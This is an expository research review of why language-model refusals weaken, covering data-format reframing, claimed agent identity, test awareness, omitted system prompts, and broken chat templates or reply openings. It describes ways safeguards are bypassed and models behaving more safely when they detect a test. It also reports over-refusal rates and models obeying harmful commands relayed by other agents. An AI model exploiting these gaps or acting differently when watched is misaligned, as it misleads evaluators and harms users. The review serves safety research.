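Programs often need a category, a score or a set of coordinates rather than a conversational answer. Safety training mostly teaches a model to respond to harmful questions with a written refusal. Other training examples teach it to follow formatting instructions, and few of these call for a refusal. A harmful request written as a data-processing task resembles both kinds of example, and the model may produce the formatted output instead of refusing. Researchers call this mismatched generalization, which means that a model's abilities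 extend to a type of request that its refusals do not cover.

The best controlled test is in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which uses 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair share an image and a harmful question, whose answer is a person, object or area in the image. In question-answering mode, the model replies in text. In object-locating mode, it returns a point or box on the image, which a robot or a program that clicks on a screen could act on directly.

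The pairs cover direct harm, social bias (picking out a person based on a stereotype) and physical safety around robots. Shayegani and colleagues tested two closed models and three open-weight ones, and another model judged the replies. All five refused less often in object-locating mode, for every type of harm. The average refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 19.4% for direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% for social bias and from 43.8% to 12.7% for physical safety.

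The true gaps may be even larger, because the judge counted an empty result, or a box around something clearly irrelevant, as a refusal. A model that tried to find the harmful target and missed badly could therefore be scored as refusing.

A format consisting only of coordinates may leave a model no room to refuse. To test this, Shayegani and colleagues compared three conditions: no system prompt, a system prompt with an instruction to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, and the same instruction with permission to return placeholder coordinates as a refusal. The table shows the results for two of the three open-weight models. The third, Molmo2-8B, has no system role, so it could not be tested this way.

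| Model and type of harm | Question, no system prompt | Locating, no system prompt | Locating, told to refuse | Locating, placeholder allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct harm | 78.0% | 9.7% | 31.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, social bias | 88.8% | 15.0% | 21.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, physical safety | 45.7% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| VisionReasoner-7B, direct harm | 41.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
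| VisionReasoner-7B, social bias | 86.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| VisionReasoner-7B, physical safety | 20.1% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The instructions helped Qwen3-VL somewhat with direct harm and made almost no difference to VisionReasoner. If a lack of room to refuse were the main problem, the placeholder should have closed most of the gap, and it didn't. It also raised Qwen3-VL's over-refusal in question-answering mode from 0.0% to 43.7% on harmless questions related to the direct-harm set.

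VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On the social-bias requests, its reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but its final answer marked a target in more than 99%. The model often gave the right objection and then produced the harmful output, much as the tool-using models described earlier wrote refusals alongside forbidden calls.

Further training of Qwen3-VL supports the explanation based on training format. Shayegani and colleagues trained one version of the model with safety examples only in question-answering form and another with safety examples only in object-locating form. In the first version, the refusal rate for direct harm rose from 78.0% to 86.5% for questions but fell from 9.7% to 1.8% for locating requests. In the second, the rates rose to 95.6% for questions and 94.2% for locating requests. At least in this model, learned refusals carried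 over from coordinates to text answers but not from text answers to coordinates.

How far this applies to text-only data processing is less certain. The open-weight models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and returning coordinates is a more specialized skill than sorting text into categories. Llama 3.1 refused some rating tasks in the bias study described earlier, so presenting a request as a labelling task does not always prevent a refusal. A direct test would pose each of a set of harmful text requests both as a question and as a labelling or extraction task, with the harm held constant.

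It is important to hold the harm constant because changing a request's form often changes what the requester gets. Jordan rewrote 265 benchmark requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The closed models tested had sometimes refused the originals, but they never refused 263 of the rewritten versions in four fresh attempts at each. Most of these answers are not failures of safety training, because an explanation is usually less dangerous than a finished tool or instructions. In the image study, however, the object-locating version was at least as easy to act on as the text version.

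### Who seems to be asking

The model receives only text, so the requester's identity can affect refusals only when the text states or implies it, for example when an agent introduces itself or a system prompt describes where the output will go. Several studies have varied such statements and found effects in different directions.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied requests for help gaining power or taking it from others, for example by displacing a superior at work. They rewrote 504 of these requests, and 192 control requests that shifted nobody's power, so that the user claimed to be an AI agent. They kept everything else the same as far as the scenario allowed. They sent both versions to 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, with a one-line system prompt and reasoning switched off.

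The models refused self-declared agents more often than humans. For requests to take power from someone else, the odds of refusal were 2.13 times as high for an agent as for a human. A model that refused a human 20% of the time would therefore refuse an agent about 35% of the time. The odds ratio was 2.01 for gaining power at nobody's expense and 2.24 for taking power from someone without gaining any. It was 1.43 for the control requests, so part of the effect is unrelated to power. More capable models showed a larger difference on the power requests.

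These requests involved no harmful or illegal means, and Martorell and colleagues caution that models might treat an agent acting through tools differently. They report that models' treatment of agents did not differ by the developer's country, but they do not compare open-weight models with closed ones. They also note that the result could give agents a reason to pose as humans. A program would not need to pose, since it can leave out its identity.

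El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) found the opposite effect in a study of personal data, *The Interlocutor Effect*. They gave four models fictional records with details such as diagnoses and account numbers, along with a policy on handling them. One sentence stated whether the output would go to a human user or to an automated agent. They tested each recipient with two output formats, ordinary text and JSON (a structured format that programs can read), and counted how often each model revealed protected details in 222 scenarios.

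| Recipient | Ordinary text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Naming an agent as the recipient raised the leak rate by 11.5 points in ordinary text, but the difference in JSON was only 0.6 points. The structured format therefore did not make the models less careful here, which is a counterexample to the image study. The leak rates are high because many scenarios used adversarial requests. In a test without them, the rate was 12%.

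Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, had the largest increase in ordinary text, from 68.0% to 91.0%, but a more controlled comparison did not confirm the effect for Llama (p = 0.558), so the 23-point increase is weak evidence. Llama's leak rate was lowest, at 59.9%, when the recipient was an agent and the format was JSON, the combination closest to an ordinary data pipeline.

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran a follow-up on GPT-4o to separate the effect of an AI recipient from that of a technical setting, adding a human software engineer as a recipient. GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 protected fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was too small to be statistically reliable. A technical setting may be enough to make the model less cautious, whether or not the recipient is a machine.

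The two studies are compatible because they measured different decisions. In *PowerBench*, the agent asked for something on its own behalf, and the claim about its identity came from the user. In the privacy study, the agent was a routine recipient of data, and its description came from the system prompt, which a deployer would normally write. A model trained to prioritize system instructions may accept a deployer's description more readily than a user's claim. Nobody has tested this explanation by moving the same statement between the system prompt and the user message.

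Simply telling a model that the requester is an AI may also have little effect. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 with questionnaires, investment games and attempts at persuasion. Telling a model only that it was talking to another AI did not increase its trust, but describing an established working relationship often did. They measured trust rather than refusals, so the result is only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

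Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that every model they tested carried out harmful commands when another agent passed them on, even models that had resisted the same commands from other sources. However, they used applications built for the experiment and changed the route and surrounding instructions along with the requester. Part of the effect may therefore come from the design of the applications rather than from how the models treat other agents.

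### Whether scripted prompts look like tests

Even an unlabelled request can contain clues about its source. For example, a blunt, self-contained harmful question with no earlier conversation looks much like an item from a refusal benchmark. If a model refuses more when a prompt resembles a test, benchmarks will overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use. A script that sends such blunt questions might then be refused as often as the benchmark is, while a program whose requests look like routine work might be refused less often.

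Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Researchers can observe it most easily in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. They can also look for it in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models can detect test-like contexts, but that different measures of this ability barely agree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes results from 37 open-weight models in which detection largely followed the benchmark's format. A script's prompts can have the same format as a benchmark's, whatever the script is for.

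Remarks about testing have become more common in newer open-weight models. The Olmo 3 family gives the clearest comparison because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. According to Bharadwaj, two versions of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model differ only in how long the final stage of reinforcement learning lasted. The overview reports that the longer training roughly doubled the rate of these remarks. This stage rewards correct answers to checkable problems, so a possible explanation is that long practice on test-like problems makes a model more likely to mention tests.

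Evidence is mixed on whether models refuse more often when they are aware of being tested. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified activations associated with this awareness in several open reasoning models and strengthened or weakened them. This changed the models' safety behaviour significantly, but the effect differed between models. The overview also cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that stated awareness was correlated with safer behaviour across models and that it caused more refusals in the open-weight Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark.

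Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), by contrast, found little effect on answers when they inserted remarks about testing into the written reasoning of open-weight models and let the models continue from there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the effect of adding or removing such remarks in open-weight reasoning models as small at most.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Feng and colleagues worked mainly with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They used a judge model to mark the sentences in which QwQ's reasoning mentioned a test, then looked for neurons (individual units inside the network) that behaved differently during those sentences. They held 5,000 of these neurons at their average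 level from the rest of the reasoning and reran the benchmarks.

Before the change, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. Holding a matched set of random neurons fixed had little effect. In QwQ, refusals also became less frequent, even in responses that had never mentioned a test. Written mentions of a test accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

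Feng and colleagues found that many of the same neurons also push the model's output towards refusal. When they preserved that effect, about half of the drop disappeared, while remarks about testing stayed rare. So a method that suppresses awareness inside the model can reduce refusals directly, even if the model never reasons that it should refuse because it is being tested. This would explain why changes to activations have had larger effects than changes to the written reasoning. Experiments on activations, including Abdelnabi and Salem's, may therefore overestimate the effect of awareness itself.

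A model may recognize a test without remarking on it. The overview describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning evaluations. Someone who checks a model's reasoning for signs of awareness could miss this effect.

The kind of test that a prompt resembles may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts the remarks of Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model, by whether they suggest that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions or its safety limits. On FORTRESS, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of ability than when it mentioned a test of safety. This is a correlation, and the model may simply mention safety tests when a request looks more dangerous.

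If the difference is causal, a model could be more likely to comply with a program's prompt because it looks like a test. A bare harmful question resembles a safety test, but a labelling task with strict formatting rules looks more like a test of ability. None of these experiments compares prompts from working programs with prompts from benchmarks. Researchers could do this by collecting the requests that ordinary scripts and agents send, matching them with benchmark items on the same subjects, and measuring both refusals and signs of test awareness in the same unmodified weights.

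## Missing and replaced system prompts

A program that calls the weights directly may leave out the system prompt that a chat product would supply, and people then say that the model ran with "no system prompt". That phrase can describe four different inputs:

- The field is absent. The program sends only a user message and the chat template adds nothing, so the text begins with the user's turn. This can also happen by accident, when a serving stack cuts off the start of an overlong prompt.
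- The field is empty. The program sends a system message with no content, and the template may still write the markers of a system turn with nothing between them.
- The template inserts a default. The program sends only a user message, but the model also receives a system prompt that its developer wrote.
- The program supplies its own text. This usually replaces the default, whether or not the program's author knew that there was one.

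Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models treat a missing system prompt differently from an empty one. Their template, in the version copied in *chat template.jinja*, checks whether the first message has the system role. If it does, the template copies the content unchanged, so an empty message stays empty. If it doesn't, the template inserts a short default that names the model and its maker and calls it a helpful assistant. A script that omits the system message and one that sends an empty string therefore give Qwen2.5 different texts, although both developers might report using no system prompt.

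### What developers ship and recommend

Qwen stopped using a default system message when it released Qwen3. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, a Qwen3 model can still name its creator when asked, so that information evidently comes from training. The old default contained nothing about harm, so dropping it removed no safety instruction.

It is less clear whether IBM's Granite 4.0 adds a default system prompt. In the example in IBM's *granite 4.0 h small*, the program sends only a user message, but the formatted text opens with a system prompt that calls for "professional, accurate, and safe" responses. According to IBM's *prompt engineering*, however, the Granite 4.0 template has no default system prompt. The two pages may describe different versions of the template. Printing the formatted text before it goes to the model shows what a particular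 copy does.

A default system prompt can also matter because the model was trained with it. IBM trained the older granite-13b-chat-v2 with instructions that describe a cautious, harmless assistant. IBM's chat mode adds the recommended format automatically, while its freeform mode leaves the system prompt to the user. A program that sends only a question in freeform mode omits those instructions, and this difference from the training text might weaken the model's refusals.

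Meta has moved away from safety instructions in the system prompt. In *Update chat template*, Meta staff told pcuenq that Llama 3.2 users shouldn't add a system prompt unless they are specifying tools. For Llama 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests a system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The prompt discourages lecturing, asks the model not to refuse political prompts, and contains no instruction to refuse anything. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* instead recommends that developers deploy separate protections alongside the model, such as Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content.

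### The default prompt that Meta withdrew

By contrast, Meta's earlier Llama 2, released in July 2023, came with a default system prompt containing instructions to give helpful, respectful and honest answers and to exclude harmful, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. *Llama 2 13B chat AWQ* reproduces this prompt.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the 70-billion-parameter version with and without this prompt. The test suite has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts. Three of the researchers labelled the replies by hand, with two labels for each reply.

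Without the default system prompt, Llama 2's full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, while its full refusals of unsafe prompts fell only from 99.5% to 97.5%. All other replies to unsafe prompts were partial refusals, with or without the system prompt. On these short and fairly obvious questions, Llama 2's refusals of unsafe prompts came from the weights, and the system prompt mainly added mistaken refusals of safe ones. Meta removed the default in response to this and other criticism.

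Mistral 7B gave the opposite result. It fully complied with 128 of the 200 unsafe prompts when it had no system prompt, but with 7 when it had a "guardrail" system prompt. The guardrail prompt also raised full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. Mistral wrote in a release note that it had deliberately left the model unmoderated. The model's refusals depended largely on the guardrail prompt, so a program that omitted it would lose most of them.

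Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast across eight seven-billion-parameter models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matched form and sampled 20 replies to each. Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful questions, with or without its safety prompt, but the prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. OpenChat 3.5 complied with 67% of harmful questions without the prompt and 12% with it. The prompt's wording also mattered. For an early Mistral 7B, the Llama 2 prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 65% to 20%, but a shortened version cut it only to 55%.

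### Recognising harm and being willing to refuse

A safety prompt might raise refusals by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it readier to refuse both. To distinguish these explanations, Zheng and colleagues examined the models' internal activations at the last token of the input. Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups towards the region where the models tended to refuse, without noticeably separating them further.

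That analysis reduces thousands of numbers to a two-dimensional picture, so it could miss something. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, gives a way to check the result from refusal rates alone. Let $H$ be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and $F$ the refusal rate on benign ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. This assumes that each prompt appears dangerous to some degree, that harmful prompts appear more dangerous on average, and that the model refuses anything above a threshold. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower $c$ means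 the model refuses more readily.

In an invented example, a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones without a safety prompt, and 93% and 26% with one:

| | $H$ | $F$ | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a safety prompt | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With a safety prompt | 93% | 26% | 1.48 | −0.64 | 2.12 | −0.42 |

The safety prompt prevents 13 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests, which may be well worth having. But it adds 16 refusals per 100 benign requests, and $d'$ has not changed. The model distinguishes the two kinds of request as well as before and has only lowered its threshold. (Youden's J would fall slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67, because it does not separate the threshold from discriminability.)

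The values of $d'$ and $c$ in the table are calculated in the same way from published refusal rates, counting only full refusals for Llama 2 and Mistral. The table adds a result from *PsychoSafe* (2026), which ran the XSTest prompts on a model before applying its own fine-tuning, with no system prompt and with a detailed safety prompt.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, without → with | Safe prompts refused, without → with | $d'$ | $c$ |
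|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5% → 99.5% | 14% → 38% | 3.0 → 2.9 | −0.4 → −1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.5% → 87.5% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.6 → 0.1 |
| *PsychoSafe* base model | 59.0% → 78.5% | 13.2% → 24.0% | 1.3 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.0 |

All three models refused more readily. Discriminability barely changed in two of them but rose considerably in Mistral. The size of that rise is uncertain, because Mistral's 0.8% refusal rate on safe prompts represents only two refusals out of 250. Still, the rise suggests that a safety prompt can do more than lower the threshold for refusal when a model has had little refusal training. Such a model may already represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, as Zheng and colleagues found, but not act on it until prompted to.

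### Seventy-two prompts on thirteen models

The most thorough test of the distinction is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which covered 13 models, ten of them open-weight, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three wordings at each of three levels of clarity: a vague statement of the priority, explicit conditions for applying it, and explicit conditions plus a rule for uncertain cases.

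For the refusal analysis, each open-weight model received the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every system prompt. A small Llama model judged the replies without seeing the request or the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth then estimated how much each factor affected $d'$ and $c$ using partial eta-squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once variation due to the other factors is set aside.

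| Factor | Effect on $d'$ | Effect on $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Prompt family therefore affected the threshold $c$ much more than discriminability $d'$. In all 13 models, prompts that put refusal first gave a lower $c$ than prompts that put answering first (0.302 versus 0.553 on average). Clearer prompts also lowered $c$, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those with a fallback rule, but clarity had no statistically significant effect on $d'$. The pattern was, if anything, stronger in the ten open-weight models, where prompt family had an effect of 0.360 on $c$ and 0.063 on $d'$.

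These changes are moderate in practice. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, about the average in the study, moving $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of benign ones from 4% to 7%. The choice of model matters far more, and no change of system prompt in the study came close to making up for a poor one. Among the open-weight models, $d'$ ranged from 0.98 for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B, whereas the average for each prompt family was between 2.25 and 2.46.

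The family that Gupta and Tanwisuth call Transform is close to what a labelling program might send. Its prompts tell the model to classify or summarise harmful text as data without following instructions inside it. The average $c$ for Transform lies between those of the refusal-first family, which had the lowest, and the answer-first family, which had the highest. An ordinary labelling prompt probably doesn't switch off refusals, although a real one would contain more than one priority.

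The judge is the weakest part of the study. In a check of 105 replies from the three closed models, its final labels matched a human rater's for 18 of 21 refusals, but for only 5 of 27 replies that set a limit while offering safe help. It labelled six of those 27 as refusals and 15 as compliance, so some of the measured shift in $c$ could reflect a change in how models phrase cautious answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth also point out that $d'$ is based only on refusals, so it can miss cases where a model recognises a harmful request and still answers it.

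Some safety prompts do more than lower the threshold for refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which a harmful aim became apparent only when a model combined scattered pieces of information. A system prompt that asked the model to consider the harm of the combined information, a check it might otherwise skip, improved safety in all three models tested, though its effect on benign requests varied. By contrast, the general safety prompts in *AOR-Bench* (2026), which measures over-refusal in models that take audio input, usually raised refusals of harmless requests. Helpfulness prompts tended to lower them, though one model, MiMo-Audio, hardly responded to either kind of prompt.

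### Leaving the prompt out altogether

Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran the requests with no system message, but they left that condition out of the statistical tests because it has no level of clarity. Their main results therefore only compare system prompts with one another. The condition may also have differed between models. If they used the standard template for Qwen2.5 72B, as they did for the models they ran on their university's cluster, the template would have inserted Qwen's default prompt when the message was omitted.

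Weidener and colleagues compared several system prompts with none in a follow-up to their biology benchmark. They took 36 of the benchmark's 141 prompts and sent each one five times to five models under four conditions. In one condition, they omitted the system field rather than sending an empty string. In the other three, the system prompt described the model as a researcher who uses judgement about dual-use risks, described the user as a credentialed researcher, or instructed the model to refuse when in doubt. The table also includes results for the same 36 prompts under the main benchmark's original system prompt.

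| Model | Original prompt | No system prompt | Model as researcher | User as researcher | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 (open) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro (closed) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |

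Across the four new conditions, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. The large changes come mostly from the instruction to refuse when in doubt, which added refusals that the models otherwise seldom made. They do not mean that the other models lose most of their refusals when a program omits the system prompt.

Removing the system prompt had no visible effect on Mistral Large 3. Its refusals went from one in 180 replies to none, but it refused too rarely to begin with for a clear drop to be possible. DeepSeek R1 refused 15.0% of the time without a system prompt and 0.0% with the original one. The 15.0% figure may be inaccurate because one judge made many errors in this condition, and different judges scored the original run. However, the same judges scored all four new conditions, and R1 still refused more with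 no system prompt than with one that vouched for the user.

The original prompt may explain R1's result. It instructs the model to answer "as completely as possible", and the two researcher prompts include similar instructions. Omitting the prompt therefore also removes an instruction that encourages helpfulness. Weidener and colleagues considered using no system prompt in the main benchmark but decided against it because, in trial runs without one, refusals of benign prompts varied more between models.

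The Claude models were steady for another reason. They refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all the conditions, as one would expect if a filter outside the model decides most of these cases. An operator's system prompt has little influence on such a filter, and downloaded weights do not include it. The two open-weight results are therefore more relevant to a program on a private machine, but they also come from hosted services, whose templates might have inserted text that Weidener and colleagues did not see.

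### What disappears with a safety prompt

A safety prompt mainly makes a model more ready to refuse. Without it, the model returns to the refusal threshold set by its training and answers more requests, both harmful and harmless. How many more harmful requests it answers depends on the weights. Llama 2 kept nearly all its refusals of plainly unsafe questions, while the early Mistral 7B lost most of them. Current models from Qwen and Meta seldom lose a safety prompt in this way, because their developers don't supply one by default. In an unattended program, these models therefore behave much as their developers intended the weights to behave on their own.

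The ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is mostly in the weights, so a model largely keeps it without the system prompt. But a model with little refusal training may need the prompt before it acts on the difference, and an instruction to check for a particular kind of harm can make a model check when it would not do so by habit. The model loses both benefits if the program omits the prompt. Adding a safety prompt does not always help much, either. In the image tests by Shayegani and colleagues, the gains were limited and inconsistent, and several models still had low refusal rates.

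Replacing a system prompt can affect refusals more than removing it. Someone writing a system prompt for a labelling job may tell the model to be thorough and helpful without considering safety, and R1's results suggest that this could lower refusals below the level with no prompt at all. This evidence comes from one model and 36 biology prompts. An operator who wants more refusals can add an instruction to refuse and accept some over-refusal. This isn't possible with malware because its author controls the system prompt, so any refusals have to come from the weights.

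## Chat templates and the first words of the reply

In some open-weight models, a small error in the chat template removes most refusals, even when the request stays the same. Safety training examples normally put the template's markers just before the refusal, and many of the refusals start with the same few words. A model trained on these examples can come to rely on that format to refuse.

### What the markers do

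A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at any token reflect only the text up to that point. The first tokens after the complete request are usually the markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) tested how much six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models depend on these markers, using harmful and harmless requests of equal length. With harmful requests, the models' attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction, shifted from the request to the markers. Leong and colleagues then replaced some activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless one. The models were more likely to comply when the replaced activations were at the markers than at the words of the request.

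Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into harmful and harmless replies, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using the model's activations at that marker. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time across several model families, including gpt-oss, and did worse with activations from the latest ordinary token. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the models use the information, but repeating the marker partway through a harmful reply also made most well-trained models break off and refuse.

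### The shallow-alignment result of 2024

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of how refusal depends on a reply's opening words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma 7B model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues wanted to know where in a reply safety training had changed these models. They compared each one with its base model, which has had pre-training but no fine-tuning. Both versions read the same harmful answer, and at each position the researchers compared the two sets of probabilities for the next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

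$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities from the safety-trained model and the base model. $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge.

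In an invented example with two possible tokens, the trained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 90% at position 1, and the base model gives it 20%. The KL divergence at that position is $D_1 = 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.8) \approx 1.15$. At position 20, the trained model's probabilities are 55% and 45%, and the base model's are 50% and 50%, so $D_{20}$ is only about 0.005. In Llama and Gemma models, divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

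A second experiment showed why changing a few tokens can be enough. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal follows an apology, so safety training could make harmful answers rare mainly by making the apology more likely.

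Ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example replies don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that covers two common training methods. A base model already tends to continue a long text in the direction it has taken, and under that condition the training signal is weak at later positions, so training mainly changes the early tokens.

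### Missing and damaged markers

If refusals depend on the markers, a small formatting error should sometimes prevent a refusal. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this effect through a mistake in another experiment. They then sent 100 harmful requests to eight open-weight models with the standard template, and again with a one-character error in it. The table shows how often the smaller version of each model replied without a recognisable refusal.

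| Model | Standard template | Template with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues identified refusals by keyword, so some replies not counted as refusals may have been nonsense rather than harmful help. A manual check found that the keyword labels were correct for 74 of 80 replies, an error rate far too small to explain Vicuna's change from 3% to 100%. Lin and colleagues think that the extra character makes the affected models more likely to produce the kind of text that usually follows it in pre-training data. The two Llama models' next-token predictions hardly changed, which shows that a model can withstand the extra character.

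Llama 2 was more sensitive when its markers were missing altogether. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested the 7B chat model on 400 direct harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of replies with the worst rating was 2.75% with the chat markers and no safety prompt, and 11.75% with a plain text format that had no markers. On AdvBench, an older, easier set of harmful requests, the share was 0.19% in both formats, so a test using only AdvBench would have missed the difference.

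Lyu and colleagues mainly studied what happens when someone fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data, in this case school mathematics problems. Their results concern modified weights, but they show how much refusals can depend on the prompt's format. Fine-tuning in the plain text format weakened refusals most in that format. The model then gave replies with the worst rating to 40.1% of harmful requests in the plain text format and to 7.8% in the chat format.

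A mismatch between the two formats can therefore be useful. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. For a model fine-tuned with the plain chat markers, adding Llama 2's safety prompt at test time reduced the share of replies with the worst rating from 11.0% to 1.1%. The model's mathematics score with the safety prompt was 30.0%, compared with 33.4% in the format used for fine-tuning and 20.3% before fine-tuning.

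Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated them directly on current open-weight models, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, so it is unclear how much a template error weakens refusals today. Newer research has focused on the first tokens of the reply.

### Opening tokens in newer models

Fixed refusal phrases are now less common. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o still use them, and 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals had identical wording. Newer models vary the wording and give reasons, which makes lists of stock phrases less reliable for detecting refusals.

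Reasoning models break the pattern in another way, because they reason before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. These models began most of their replies to harmful requests with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. The researchers also compared activity linked to refusal inside three of these models with the same activity in ordinary chat models from the same families. It was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read the request, but at the first generated token it fell sharply in the reasoning models and stayed high in the chat models.

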